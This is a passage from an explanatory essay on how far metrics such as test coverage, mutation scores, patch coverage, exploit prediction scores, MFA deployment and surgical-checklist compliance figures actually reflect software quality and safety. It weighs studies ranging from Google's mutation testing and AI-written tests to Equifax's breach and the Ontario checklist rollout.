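Groce and colleagues offer a way to reconcile such results. Their "weak coverage hypothesis" is that coverage can distinguish between suites produced by different methods, but not between suites that differ only by chance. They generated 192 suites for each of two versions of Mozilla's JavaScript engine. In each version, branch coverage correlated moderately with the number of real bugs found (0.31 and 0.36). But half of the suites came from an improved test generator, which raised both coverage and the number of bugs found. When they analyzed each generator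 and version separately, the correlation disappeared in three of the four groups.

A team with 85% coverage probably tests its code better than a team with 30%, but the difference between 84% and 86% means very little. The first team's software may be better because of how the team works, so the second team wouldn't necessarily get the same benefit by raising its coverage to 85%.

### Bugs that people later fixed

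Mutants are artificial, and a firm cares more about the bugs that reach its users. In *Can Testedness be Effectively Measured?*, Ahmed, Gopinath and colleagues (2016) examined 49 open-source Java projects as they stood on 1 December 2014. For each statement, they recorded whether any test ran it and what share of its mutants the tests caught. They then counted the bug fixes each statement received after that date, until someone first changed it for another reason.

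Statements covered by tests went on to receive an average of 0.68 bug fixes, compared with 1.20 for uncovered statements. For methods (named blocks of code that do one job), the averages were 0.40 and 0.87. Code with a mutation score of at least 75% received about half as many fixes as code with a lower score.

Yet the correlation between coverage and later fixes was weak, at about −0.1 for single statements. The number of fixes per statement varies greatly for other reasons, so coverage is a poor guide to whether a particular line has a bug. But a firm with a million lines of code cares about the average, and a 43% difference is large.

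This comparison avoids the argument over suite size, because a large suite can make the lines it runs less buggy than neighbouring lines only if running them matters. It doesn't rule out that programmers test the code they have also written most carefully. The software that sorted the changes also recognised only 43% of the bug fixes in a trial. Even so, this is the most direct evidence here that more coverage goes with fewer bugs. The clearest difference is between code that no test runs and code that at least one test runs.

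### Checking the lines that just changed

Programmers can also calculate coverage for only new or changed lines, which they call *patch coverage* or diff coverage. This is unrelated to the share of computers that have a security patch. If a programmer adds 100 untested lines to a project with 100,000 lines and 80% coverage, overall coverage falls only to 79.92%, but patch coverage is 0%.

Patch coverage measures only the few lines in a change, which everyone can see, and the author gets the figure while they still remember the code. A reviewer can ask for a test before accepting the change. But old untested code stays out of the figure until somebody edits it, and a change can break code elsewhere that the figure doesn't include.

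Ivanković, Just and Fraser (2019) report in *Code coverage at Google* that the company calculated coverage for a billion lines of code every day, and that showing it to the reviewers of each change was a key part of making it useful. On Google's testing blog, Ivanković (2014) described three camps: those who would enforce a minimum on all code, those who use coverage only to find gaps, and those who think it does harm by creating false confidence. Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020) support using coverage to assess risk and find gaps.

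A later Google paper, *Productive Coverage* (Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues, 2024), notes that the established measures weight every statement or branch equally, as count coverage does. A line that formats a log message therefore counts as much as one that checks a password.

Google has also made mutation testing practical, mainly by generating far fewer mutants. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale*, say that the traditional method was infeasible for a codebase of about two billion lines. Developers also judged 85% of the mutants they first saw to be unproductive. The company's tool now mutates only changed lines and shows the results during code review. According to *Sentinel* (2021), the tool makes at most one mutant for each covered line and filters out those unlikely to interest anyone. Developers came to rate about 75% of the mutants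 as useful, a figure cited in *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020), a study at Facebook.

Petrović and colleagues give an example of what the tool adds. A function copies text into a buffer and returns the buffer, and the only test checks that the function returned something. Coverage is complete, but the test still passes when the tool deletes the line that copies the text, which shows the reviewer that no test checks the buffer's contents.

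*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) studied almost 15 million mutants created at Google over six years. Developers on projects that had used the tool for longer tended to write more tests, and tests that caught mutants would also have caught real bugs. The growth in tests could partly reflect projects maturing, but that doesn't explain the link to real bugs as easily. *Sentinel* notes that Google doesn't use a mutation score to judge its tests, because its tool creates only a limited selection of the possible mutants. Developers instead get specific gaps to fix.

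### The aviation rule

Aviation offers the strongest case for a compulsory coverage figure. Under DO-178B, a standard for software on aircraft, tests must fully satisfy MC/DC for any software whose failure could bring down the aircraft. Groce and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration won't approve the software otherwise. The standard has weaker coverage rules for software whose faults could do less harm.

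The coverage rule is also only one part of the standard. Engineers must write down what the software should do, link each requirement to its code and tests, and write the tests from the requirements, with the expected results. They then measure coverage, and if the tests leave some code unrun, they must find out why. A test or requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose and need to be removed. For the most critical software, someone other than the author must verify much of the work. The standard also requires reviews, records of problems and control over changes.

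This order of work prevents much of what went wrong in the shipping example. An engineer who starts from the rule "free at $50 or more" would probably test an order of exactly $50 and expect a fee of zero. The standard also calls for tests at such boundary values. The coverage figure then helps show whether the requirements and tests left anything out. A team that wrote tests only to reach the figure would lose that benefit.

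It is less clear how much MC/DC adds to the other steps. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that the rule may raise costs without improving quality, but their data can't show whether it does, because even the full test suites of their five programs reached only 9% to 70% on a similar measure, well below the 100% that aviation requires. A low rate of software failures on aircraft wouldn't prove that MC/DC works either, because the same software has to go through all the other steps.

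### When AI writes the tests

AI agents now write many tests. *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) examined 2,232 test-related changes to software projects and found that agents had made 16.4% of the changes that added tests. The agents' tests raised coverage about as much as people's did. The study did not determine how many faults the tests would catch, but other research from 2026 has measured this.

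*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compared three coding agents with human developers.

| Who wrote the tests | Line coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 90.5% | 75.2% |
| Cursor | 87.5% | 64.7% |
| Codex | 75.5% | 54.6% |
| Human developers | 73.0% | 56.6% |

Tests with higher coverage mostly caught more faults, as the weak coverage hypothesis would suggest when the tests come from different authors. But Codex had slightly more coverage than the human developers and caught slightly fewer faults.

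Agents have more trouble writing strong tests when they must work from a written specification. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had the best mutation score, at 55.5%, and every other agent scored below 40%. Most of the models still had validity scores of 88% to 96%, so a manager could easily mistake their tests for thorough ones.

Tests also tend to miss unusual inputs. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo et al., 2026) examined 14,320 sets of tests that four models wrote for complex Java functions. The tests covered more than 93% of the relevant true-or-false inputs, but only 38.8% of the empty inputs, 34.8% of the missing ones and 23.8% of the negative ones. They scored 0.10 out of 1 for checking error-handling code. If serious failures tend to start with unusual inputs, the coverage figure for these tests overstates the protection they give. Shi and colleagues note that tests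 written by people have the same bias.

A project-wide coverage figure can hide such gaps. For software that runs AI agents, *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) therefore measures coverage of the code that depends on the model separately from coverage of the whole project.

In the largest of these studies, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026), 11 models, mostly from 2025, wrote about 101,000 tests for 318 Java methods that had once contained a real bug. In one version of the experiment, the models saw the corrected code, and Zhao and colleagues checked whether the tests would catch the old bug if it came back. Models whose tests had higher branch coverage tended to catch more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86, but among suites by the same model the correlation was typically below 0.2. Groce and colleagues had found the same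 pattern with their test generators.

In the other version, the models were given the code with the bug still in it, and coverage no longer predicted whether the tests would find the bug, even when comparing models. Models often treat the code as correct. For example, one buggy method treated two identical pieces of text as different because the program stored them differently, and the model wrote a test that required this wrong answer.

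An agent that saw only the code might write a test requiring the shipping function to return $5 for a $50 order from a non-member. The test would pass and could raise coverage, but it would fail once somebody fixed the bug. An agent that also had the shop's written rule would be more likely to write a correct test. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which documentation helped models work out what faulty code was meant to do.

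## Does patching more systems prevent more attacks?

A security patch prevents only the attacks that would have used the flaw it fixes. Attackers never use most published flaws, so a firm can install thousands of patches without preventing an attack, or install a few and prevent many. Security companies record which flaws attackers use, so researchers can check how well firms choose which flaws to patch.

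Security teams call these flaws *vulnerabilities*. A public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, numbers its entries (CVEs). An *exploit* is code that uses a flaw to attack a computer. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw's severity from 0 to 10.

### All flaws, or the ones attackers use

A firm can report the share of all known flaws it has fixed, or the share of exploited flaws it has fixed. *Prioritization to Prediction*, a 2018 report from the security research firm Cyentia Institute, calls the second figure *coverage*. It also defines *efficiency*, the share of the firm's fixes that went to exploited flaws.

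Suppose a firm has 1,000 known flaws and attackers use 100 of them. The firm fixes 300 flaws, including 60 that attackers use. It has fixed 30% of all flaws, its coverage is 60%, and its efficiency is 20%. Picking 300 flaws at random would have given it, on average, 30% coverage and 10% efficiency, so it did twice as well as chance on both measures. The improvement over chance is always the same for both measures, because in each case it equals the number of exploited flaws the firm fixed divided by the number it would be expected to fix at random.

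Coverage in this sense is a crude form of risk-weighted coverage, with exploited flaws weighted one and all others zero.

Cyentia applied these measures to 94,597 CVEs. Its sources had detected attacks using fewer than 2% of them, but exploit code was public for about 22%. Cyentia counted the 23% that met either condition as exploited. It then calculated how a firm would have done by following various patching rules.

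| Which flaws the firm fixes | Number of fixes | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 5 or above | 67,300 | 81% | 26% |
| CVSS score of 7 or above | 36,742 | 53% | 31% |
| CVSS score of 8 or above | 13,964 | 15% | 23% |
| Cyentia's prediction model, balanced setting | 19,154 | 62% | 61% |
| Cyentia's prediction model, broad setting | 32,467 | 82% | 48% |

An example policy from FIRST was to fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or above. This was the best of the CVSS rules, but more than two-thirds of the work went to flaws with no known exploit. Fixing only flaws that scored 8 or above did no better than picking at random. The model also used the wording of each flaw's description and the websites that discussed it, and it reached higher coverage than the 7-or-above rule with about half as many fixes.

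All the efficiency figures depend on the loose definition of "exploited". Only about 1,700 of the flaws were known to have been used in real attacks. Even if the 7-or-above rule had included all of them, they would have accounted for less than 5% of its fixes.

Kenna Security, which commissioned the report and supplied the data, sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first. It therefore had an interest in a finding that simple rules work badly and prediction works well.

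### What firms actually fixed

The first report tested rules on a public list. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 2*, also commissioned by Kenna, used data from late 2018 on more than 500 of Kenna's client organisations. It counted each flaw once for every machine that had it, so one CVE on 1,000 laptops counted as 1,000 flaws.

These organisations had fixed about 60% of all the flaws on their machines and 70% of those with known exploits. Their coverage was therefore only slightly better than the 60% expected from fixing the same number at random. Their efficiency was 18% based on the report's counts (its summary says 16%), compared with about 16% for random choice.

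Part of the reason is that many patches fix several flaws. About half of the patches Cyentia examined fixed two or more CVEs. Suppose a firm installs ten patches that fix five flaws each, and six of those patches each fix one exploited flaw. The firm's efficiency is 12% if we count flaws (6 of 50) and 60% if we count patches (6 of 10). Counting patches is a fairer measure of the firm's decisions, because the firm can't choose which of a patch's flaws to fix.

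Cyentia recalculated efficiency in this way for 12 firms, and it rose for all of them, though by very different amounts. The best and worst firms were still about 50 percentage points apart on both coverage and efficiency. Some firms apparently do choose what to patch much better than others, but the average for all 500 firms doesn't show this difference.

Neither coverage figure measures how long fixes took. In the same 12 firms, 31% of flaws were fixed within 30 days, half within 90 days and 82% within a year. A firm that reports its coverage at the end of the year counts a patch installed on the second day the same as one installed in the eleventh month, when attackers may already have exploited the flaw.

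### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a free score meant to help firms choose which flaws to patch. It estimates the chance that attackers will try to use a flaw in the next 30 days. The third version used 1,477 pieces of information about each flaw, such as its age, its vendor, whether exploit code was public and how often people had mentioned it on Twitter.

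*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) tested that version on attacks detected in December 2022. It counted a flaw as "exploited" only if sensors had recorded an attempt to use it that month, which is a stricter definition than the one in Cyentia's reports.

| Which flaws the firm fixes | Share of all CVEs | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 9.1 or above | 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
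| Highest EPSS scores | 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| Flaws in Metasploit, a public attack toolkit | 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |
| Flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |

For the same amount of work, a firm using EPSS would have fixed nearly three times as many of the exploited flaws as one using CVSS. To reach 82% coverage, it would have had to fix 58% of all published flaws using CVSS, but only 7% using EPSS. Kenna and Cyentia had found that companies fixed an average of about 15.5% of their open flaws in a month, so fixing 58% is well beyond what most firms can do.

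This support for the earlier reports isn't fully independent, because Jacobs and a co-author worked at Cyentia. The model's training data also came from the same companies' sensors as the test results, so its predictions may partly reflect which attacks those sensors are good at detecting. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that the sensors mostly detect attacks that arrive over a network. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) notes that FIRST does not share the model's data or code, so outsiders can't easily check.

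Outsiders can still test the scores. In *Ties at the Top* (2026), Martinuz and Ceravolo, two researchers at the University of Milan, looked up the EPSS and CVSS scores that each flaw had 30 days after it was published. They then tested which score would have better identified the flaws that joined the US government's list over the next 180 days, limiting each method to 5% of the flaws.

Among 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025, 40 later joined the list. EPSS selected 16 of them and CVSS selected 5, while a random 5% would have included about two. Of the 11 from the first three months of 2026, EPSS selected 3 and CVSS selected 4, but 11 flaws are too few to show much. Over both periods, EPSS selected 19 of the 51 and CVSS selected 9.

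CVSS did poorly partly because it gives so many flaws the same score. In the 2025 test, 1,678 of the 1,919 places went to flaws that all scored 9.8 and were chosen by a tie-breaking rule. Even the best possible choice among those flaws would have raised the total only from 5 to 9, so EPSS was clearly better in that period.

However, EPSS found only 40% of the dangerous flaws in 2025, far below the 90% in the earlier study by Jacobs and colleagues. The Milan test was harder because it left out flaws that were already on the government's list by the thirtieth day. The earlier study included old flaws that attackers had presumably used before, and it is easier to predict that an attack will continue than that one will start. A firm that patches by EPSS will probably prevent more attacks than one that patches by severity, but it should expect attacks through flaws with low scores.

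A low score can also mislead because EPSS estimates only how likely an attack is, not how much damage it would do or how well a particular firm has protected the machine. The firm still has to judge which machines matter most, such as a payroll server over a spare laptop.

### Lists with deadlines

The list in these studies is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains. A 2021 CISA directive requires federal agencies to fix every flaw on the list by a set date. At first, the default deadline was two weeks, or six months for flaws assigned an identifier before 2021.

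An agency that fixed every flaw on the list in December 2022 would have fixed only 5.9% of the flaws that sensors detected attackers trying to use that month. Such a list is still an attractive goal because it is short, attackers have used every flaw on it, and an auditor can easily check whether an agency met the deadlines.

The 5.9% probably makes the list look worse than it is. The sensors counted every attempt, even if it failed or the target didn't have the flaw, and couldn't distinguish criminals from researchers. CISA is more selective, so an average flaw on its list may well cause more harm than an average flaw in the sensor data. The comparison still suggests that firms should treat the list as a minimum.

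Deadlines that start when a flaw joins the list also start late, because somebody has already used the flaw in an attack. Martinuz and Ceravolo published counts that can be used to estimate how much warning firms get. Of the 2025 flaws that joined the list within seven months of publication, 53% were on it within a week and 70% within 30 days. The 12 firms in Cyentia's second report had fixed only 31% of their flaws after 30 days. They may have fixed the most urgent ones faster, but a firm working at that average pace would often be too late.

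### More flaws and less time

AI tools that search code for flaws could make this harder by adding to the number of flaws firms must deal with and helping attackers exploit them sooner. The number is growing. Organisations published about 300 CVEs a week in 2018, or about 43 a day. The Milan figures average 138 a day for March to December 2025 and 181 a day for the first three months of 2026, a rise of 31%.

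AI has plausibly caused some of this growth, but nobody has separated its effect from those of other causes, such as the larger number of organisations that can register a CVE. In April 2026, the US agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database responded to the record volume by saying it would no longer routinely score a flaw's severity when the organisation that registered it had already done so.

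This growth affects the two kinds of coverage differently. Suppose a firm has fixed 60 of its 100 known flaws when an AI tool finds another 31 that have been in its software for years. The share of known flaws it has fixed falls from 60% to 46%, although its software is as weak as before. If attackers don't know about the 31 flaws, the firm is better off, because it can now fix them first. But a manager judged on the share of known flaws fixed would have reason to regret running the tool.

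A flaw becomes more dangerous once it is public, because attackers can read the same description as the firm. Even in Cyentia's 2018 data, more than half of exploits appeared within two weeks before or after the flaw was published. An attacker with an AI model that can write exploits should need less time.

The early 2026 figures fit this expectation but don't confirm it. Of the flaws published from January to March that joined the US list within seven months, 61% were on it within a week, up from 53% for the 2025 flaws. The 2026 group has only 44 flaws, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The figures also use the dates when CISA listed the flaws, and the first attacks may have come much earlier. Since the newest of these flaws dates from March, the figures cannot show the full effect of AI models released later in the year.

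AI can speed up defence as well. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams built systems that found flaws and wrote patches automatically. But firms still have to test a patch before they install it on machines that customers depend on. If AI makes patches quicker to write but not to test, firms may just have more patches waiting to be tested.

### The server that the scan missed

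A firm can fix a flaw only on the machines where it knows the flaw exists. In 2017, attackers stole the personal information of at least 145.5 million people from Equifax, an American company that keeps records of people's borrowing. They got in through a flaw that Equifax had already been warned about and had a deadline to patch.

The flaw was in Apache Struts, a widely used set of tools for building websites. According to *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, a government team publicised the flaw on 8 March. Two days later, intruders scanned Equifax's systems and found the flaw in the portal where people dispute errors in their credit records.

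Equifax's rules required staff to install the patch within 48 hours. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, says the security team sent the warning to more than 400 employees on 9 March. But the mailing list was out of date, and the people responsible for the portal weren't on it.

The company had a second chance to find the problem when it scanned its network for the flaw within about a week. On 15 March alone, it scanned 958 internet-facing systems twice and found nothing. According to IT World Canada's *Congress report*, a congressional committee later heard that one scan had failed because it checked the server's main directory, while Struts was in a subdirectory.

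Equifax could have reported 100% patch coverage based on its scans, because the portal would have been missing from the denominator. Patching faster would not have helped, because nobody knew the portal needed the patch.

Equifax also had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of an attack. The device needed a digital certificate to read encrypted traffic, but the certificate had expired about ten months before the breach, so encrypted traffic passed through uninspected. A count of the traffic passing through the device would still have looked normal throughout. The attackers took data for about 76 days from 13 May, running some 9,000 database queries. The device detected signs of the intrusion soon after an administrator renewed the certificate on 29 July.

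GAO relied on Equifax's documents and interviews with its officials, and did not independently check the company's security. Equifax seems unlikely to have invented the main facts, since they embarrass it. One breach is not enough to estimate how often scans fail in this way, but this one shows how much harm a missed server can do. Because Equifax had not separated its databases from one another, the attackers got from the portal's three databases into another 48.

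### Checking logins on only some accounts

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen password isn't enough to log in. Firms often introduce it for some logins before others. Attackers may then still be able to use stolen passwords on the logins without MFA, much as car thieves turned to cars without locks.

Insurance records give some idea of how much partial protection helps. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, compares the broker's clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims and reported incidents from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it divides the incident rate among firms without the control by the rate among firms with it, so a ratio above 1 means that firms with the control had incidents less often.

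| Where the firm required MFA | Ratio |
|---|---|
| All remote logins to the company network | 1.25 |
| All administrator accounts | 0.85 |
| The most critical data and systems | 0.84 |
| All three | 1.44 |

Firms that required MFA in all three places were about 31% less likely to have an incident than firms without these controls. Individually, the controls had a weak relationship with incidents or none. Two of the ratios are below 1, which Marsh McLennan treats as no discernible effect. That is more sensible than the literal reading, that MFA on administrator accounts made firms less safe. Another possible explanation is that the firms that protected these accounts had more to steal.

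Scott Stransky, who ran the centre that did the analysis, told Cybersecurity Dive that many companies add MFA to some systems "so that they can rightfully say they have MFA". Such a firm would get full credit on an insurance form that asked only a yes-or-no question about MFA.

The same data allows a rare direct test of whether firms that patch faster suffer fewer attacks. The incident rate was 2.19 times as high at other firms as at firms that aimed to patch high-severity flaws (CVSS 7.0 to 8.9) within a week. For critical flaws (CVSS 9.0 or above), the ratio was only 1.57.

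Only unusually careful firms may promise to fix less severe flaws so quickly. That is a likelier explanation for the result than that fixing these flaws quickly protects firms more than fixing critical ones quickly. 24% of firms had that target for less severe flaws, compared with 53% for critical flaws. Careful firms probably do many other things well, and Marsh McLennan looked at each control separately, without adjusting for the others. Firms also described their own controls, and the patching questions asked about their targets, which they may not have met. So the ratio of 2.19 probably exaggerates what a firm would gain just by patching faster.

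The broker's 2025 follow-up again stressed that firms should deploy controls throughout the organisation and configure them properly (Beard, *Marsh report urges focus on proper implementation of security controls*, 2025). It also found fewer breach-related claims among firms that regularly rehearsed their response to a break-in (Marsh McLennan, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control*, 2025). Rehearsals might help a firm stop an intrusion before it leads to a claim, but they can't keep an attacker out. Some of that difference, too, is probably due to the kind of firm that chooses to rehearse.

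## Do completed checklists and compliance records show that people are safer?

Insurance questionnaires are a weak test of whether security controls work, partly because firms describe their own controls. Surgery allows a better test of checklists, because hospitals routinely record deaths and researchers can watch operations to see whether staff did what the checklist says they did.

### Eight hospitals try a checklist

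The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The team confirms some aloud before the anaesthetic, some before the first cut, and the rest before the patient leaves the theatre. The team checks things like who the patient is, whether the patient has had antibiotics in the past hour, and whether all the sponges and needles are accounted for.

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) followed 3,733 patients at eight hospitals in eight countries before introducing the checklist and 3,955 afterward. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. If the checklist caused the whole difference, it prevented major complications in one patient in 25.

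The study also tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and checking the patient's airway. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%, so staff still missed at least one step for 43% of patients. The individual hospitals' results before and after the checklist don't follow a simple pattern.

| Hospital | All six steps done | Antibiotics on time | Major complications |
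|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (high-income country) | 94% → 94% | 98% → 97% | 11.6% → 7.0% |
| 2 (high-income country) | 4% → 55% | 57% → 77% | 7.8% → 6.3% |
| 3 (high-income country) | 31% → 51% | 84% → 88% | 13.5% → 9.7% |
| 4 (high-income country) | 67% → 64% | 80% → 82% | 7.5% → 5.5% |
| 5 | 0% → 0% | 30% → 96% | 21.4% → 5.5% |
| 6 | 1% → 18% | 25% → 51% | 10.1% → 9.7% |
| 7 | 47% → 92% | 43% → 92% | 12.4% → 8.0% |
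| 8 | 0% → 52% | 18% → 78% | 6.1% → 3.6% |

At hospitals 1, 4 and 5, the share of patients who received all six steps hardly changed, yet complications fell by 40%, 27% and 74%. At hospital 2, the share rose by 52 percentage points, but complications fell by only 19%.

One reason is that the "all six" measure gives a team that misses one step the same score as a team that misses five. Staff at hospital 5 almost never recorded an airway check, so the hospital's score stayed at zero even as they began giving nearly every patient antibiotics on time. Wound infections there fell from 20.5% of patients to 3.6%. The three hospitals with the largest rises in timely antibiotics (5, 7 and 8) were also among the four with the largest falls in complications. This fits earlier research, which found that well-timed antibiotics prevent at least a third of wound infections.

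Antibiotics can't explain the improvement at hospital 1, where staff were already doing nearly everything on the list. Its patients may have benefited from the introductions and briefings that the checklist requires. None of the eight hospitals had held formal team briefings before, and Haynes and colleagues had no way to measure how well teams carried them out.

Staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the study (the *Hawthorne effect*). The results persisted whether or not a data collector was in the room, which is some evidence against this. But staff had attended lectures on the checklist or received other guidance, so they knew that somebody was interested in the results.

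### A whole province adopts it

The Canadian province of Ontario tried the surgical checklist on a much larger scale. From July 2010, it made its hospitals publish the share of operations in which staff used the checklist. A coordinator at each hospital, often a nurse, typically decided whether the team had completed it. The province-wide figure was 92% for April to June 2010 and never fell below 98% after that.

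*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after the checklist was introduced. Adjusted for differences between patients, the death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that could be due to chance. The complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%.

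Of 17 complications, only unplanned returns to the operating theatre clearly became less common. Blood clots in deep veins and prolonged ventilator use became slightly more common, though a few of 17 comparisons are likely to show changes by chance. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications afterwards, and three had significantly more.

In the eight-hospital study, just over half of patients received all six steps, and deaths fell by nearly half. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist almost every time, but deaths hardly changed. These results are a problem for anyone who relies on compliance figures. However, the two percentages measure different things. Haynes and colleagues counted patients who received particular kinds of care, while the Ontario figure is the share of operations with a recorded checklist.

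### What observers saw

Researchers who watched surgery found that completed checklists often overstated what teams had done. In *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading*, an audit of patients' notes showed 100% compliance, but observers in the operating theatre initially recorded 3.5%.

Comparisons with video have found smaller gaps between records and practice than the audit of patients' notes did. Surgical Safety Technologies, which sells a recording system for operating theatres and benefits from findings that paper records are unreliable, describes a study of 45 operations in 2021. The quality of checklist completion was 89% according to the medical records, but reviewers who watched the video scored it at 47%. In another study that the company summarises, teams reported completing 95.5% of the items on average, but video showed that they completed 46.8%.

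Other evidence supports this. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review that included 13 studies of compliance, found that teams started the checklist in more than 90% of cases but that the share they completed varied widely. Completion was lowest, at below 50%, for the last part, which is done before the patient leaves the theatre. A study summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring variation in use of the WHO surgical safety checklist* (2016) also found wide variation when observers used a standard method. Colorado hospitals reported that the checklist was standard practice, but according to Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, a statewide survey indicated that its use was inconsistent.

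Some of the gap comes from what people count as "done", since a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is still washing. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013), which covered 294 operations in Britain, therefore assessed whether the team had communicated all the information, whether everyone was present, and whether people took an active part. Ordinary compliance records don't include the last two.

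A team can also skip a checklist item and still do the work it covers. In the eight-hospital study, staff counted the sponges in 85% of cases even before they had the checklist. A team that skips the final read-through may well have counted them too, so a low observed score can make patients look less protected than they are.

### Why the large effect disappeared

Ontario's result may have been disappointing because the study was too small, the hospitals introduced the checklist badly, the records were false, or the checklist does less than the first study suggested.

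Size can explain only part of it. The Ontario data are consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. That rules out a fall of nearly half, like the one in the eight hospitals, but not a smaller benefit. If the drop from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which is well worth the few minutes a checklist takes.

In smaller studies, an apparent improvement may be due to chance. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a British study of 965 orthopaedic patients in which the death rate fell from 1.9% to 1.6%. With so few patients, that is a difference of one or two deaths, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

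It is harder to judge whether poor implementation explains the Ontario result. Ontario didn't require formal team training, and Urbach and colleagues note that most of the studies that found large benefits had combined a checklist with training or used a much longer one. But 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort, and hospitals that adopted the checklist early, presumably with more enthusiasm, did no better than those that adopted it late. Training doesn't guarantee a benefit. In an American study in the same review, teams received training and coaching, and deaths went from 0.9% to 1.0%. Infections fell by half after bowel surgery, but not after several other kinds of surgery.

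False records would explain why a 98% figure came with so little improvement. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* expresses this suspicion in its title and reports on an editorial that Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, wrote to accompany the Ontario study.

A rough calculation shows how much false recording would explain the smaller fall in deaths in Ontario. In the four pilot hospitals in high-income countries, deaths fell by a third, from 0.9% to 0.6%. If a checklist has that effect when a team uses it properly and none when somebody merely ticks the boxes, a 9% fall across Ontario would mean that teams used it properly in about 27% of operations. That figure is believable given what observers have seen elsewhere.

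But the death rates would look the same if every team in Ontario had used the checklist properly and it prevented only 9% of deaths, which is also plausible. The one-third fall in deaths at the richer pilot hospitals was not statistically significant. Many hospitals in rich countries were already doing most of the steps, so the checklist had less to add. Both studies also compared one period with another without a control group, and hospitals are more likely to publish results that show an improvement.

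Scotland's results are more encouraging. *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland* (Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, 2018) found that surgical deaths fell there. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national patient safety initiative, so the checklist's effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the initiative. Several of the researchers, including Haynes and Lipsitz, had also worked on the eight-hospital study.

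The checklist probably prevents some deaths, though fewer than half in a well-run hospital, and Ontario's teams probably used it less thoroughly than they reported. Researchers would have to observe operations and count deaths in the same hospitals to determine how much each factor matters.

### Hospitals that said they used encryption

Hospitals also have to protect patients' records, and the usual evidence of compliance is that they own the right software. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it.

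Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, tested whether American hospitals that used encryption lost less data. They had records on 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008. Hospitals reported in an annual survey whether they used encryption, but not how much of their data they encrypted. To measure losses, the study used a list of publicised incidents that volunteers had compiled from news stories and public records requests. In an average year, 1.9% of the hospitals appeared on the list.

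Hospitals with encryption were more likely to be on the list than those without it. After adjusting for hospital size, spending and other software, Miller and Tucker estimated the difference at 0.4 percentage points a year.

This could easily mislead, because a hospital with more sensitive data has more reason to buy encryption and more to lose. Miller and Tucker therefore looked for hospitals that had adopted it for an unrelated reason. Many states had passed laws requiring organisations to tell people when they lost their data, and some of these laws exempted encrypted data, which gave hospitals a legal reason to buy encryption software. In states with a blanket exemption, the share of hospitals using encryption rose from 38% before the law to 52% after it, compared with a rise from 50% to 54% in states whose laws had no exemption.

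The estimate grew to 1.5 percentage points when it was based only on the encryption adoption that these exceptions explained. About half of the hospitals had encryption, so this estimate would mean that encryption more than doubled a hospital's chance of a publicised loss.

Encryption is unlikely to do that much damage. The study counts publicly reported data losses, whether or not anyone could read the data. If a thief steals an encrypted laptop and can't unlock it, the encryption has worked, but the theft still counts as a loss. The study therefore can't show that patients came to more harm.

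The increase in fraud is harder to explain away, because employees who misuse records can usually read them despite encryption. When Miller and Tucker split the losses by cause and used the legal exceptions again, only fraud showed a statistically clear increase. They suggest that hospitals with encryption may have grown complacent about which employees could open the records. They also suspect that staff took less care of equipment they believed was safe, though they had no data on how staff behaved. At a Detroit hospital, a thief took a nurse's encrypted laptop, which held the details of 28,400 patients. The nurse had kept the username and password with it.

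The larger estimate may also reflect which hospitals the laws influenced. Miller and Tucker point out that hospitals buying encryption to qualify for a legal exception may install it less thoroughly than those buying it to protect patients, although both would have answered yes to the survey.

### Adopting a control for show

Organisational sociologists call the first hospital's behaviour *symbolic adoption*. An organisation takes up a practice to satisfy regulators, customers or the public but changes little about how people work. *Substantive adoption* means that the practice becomes part of the work. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter*, compare symbolic adoption to putting an alarm company's sticker in the window of a house that has no alarm.

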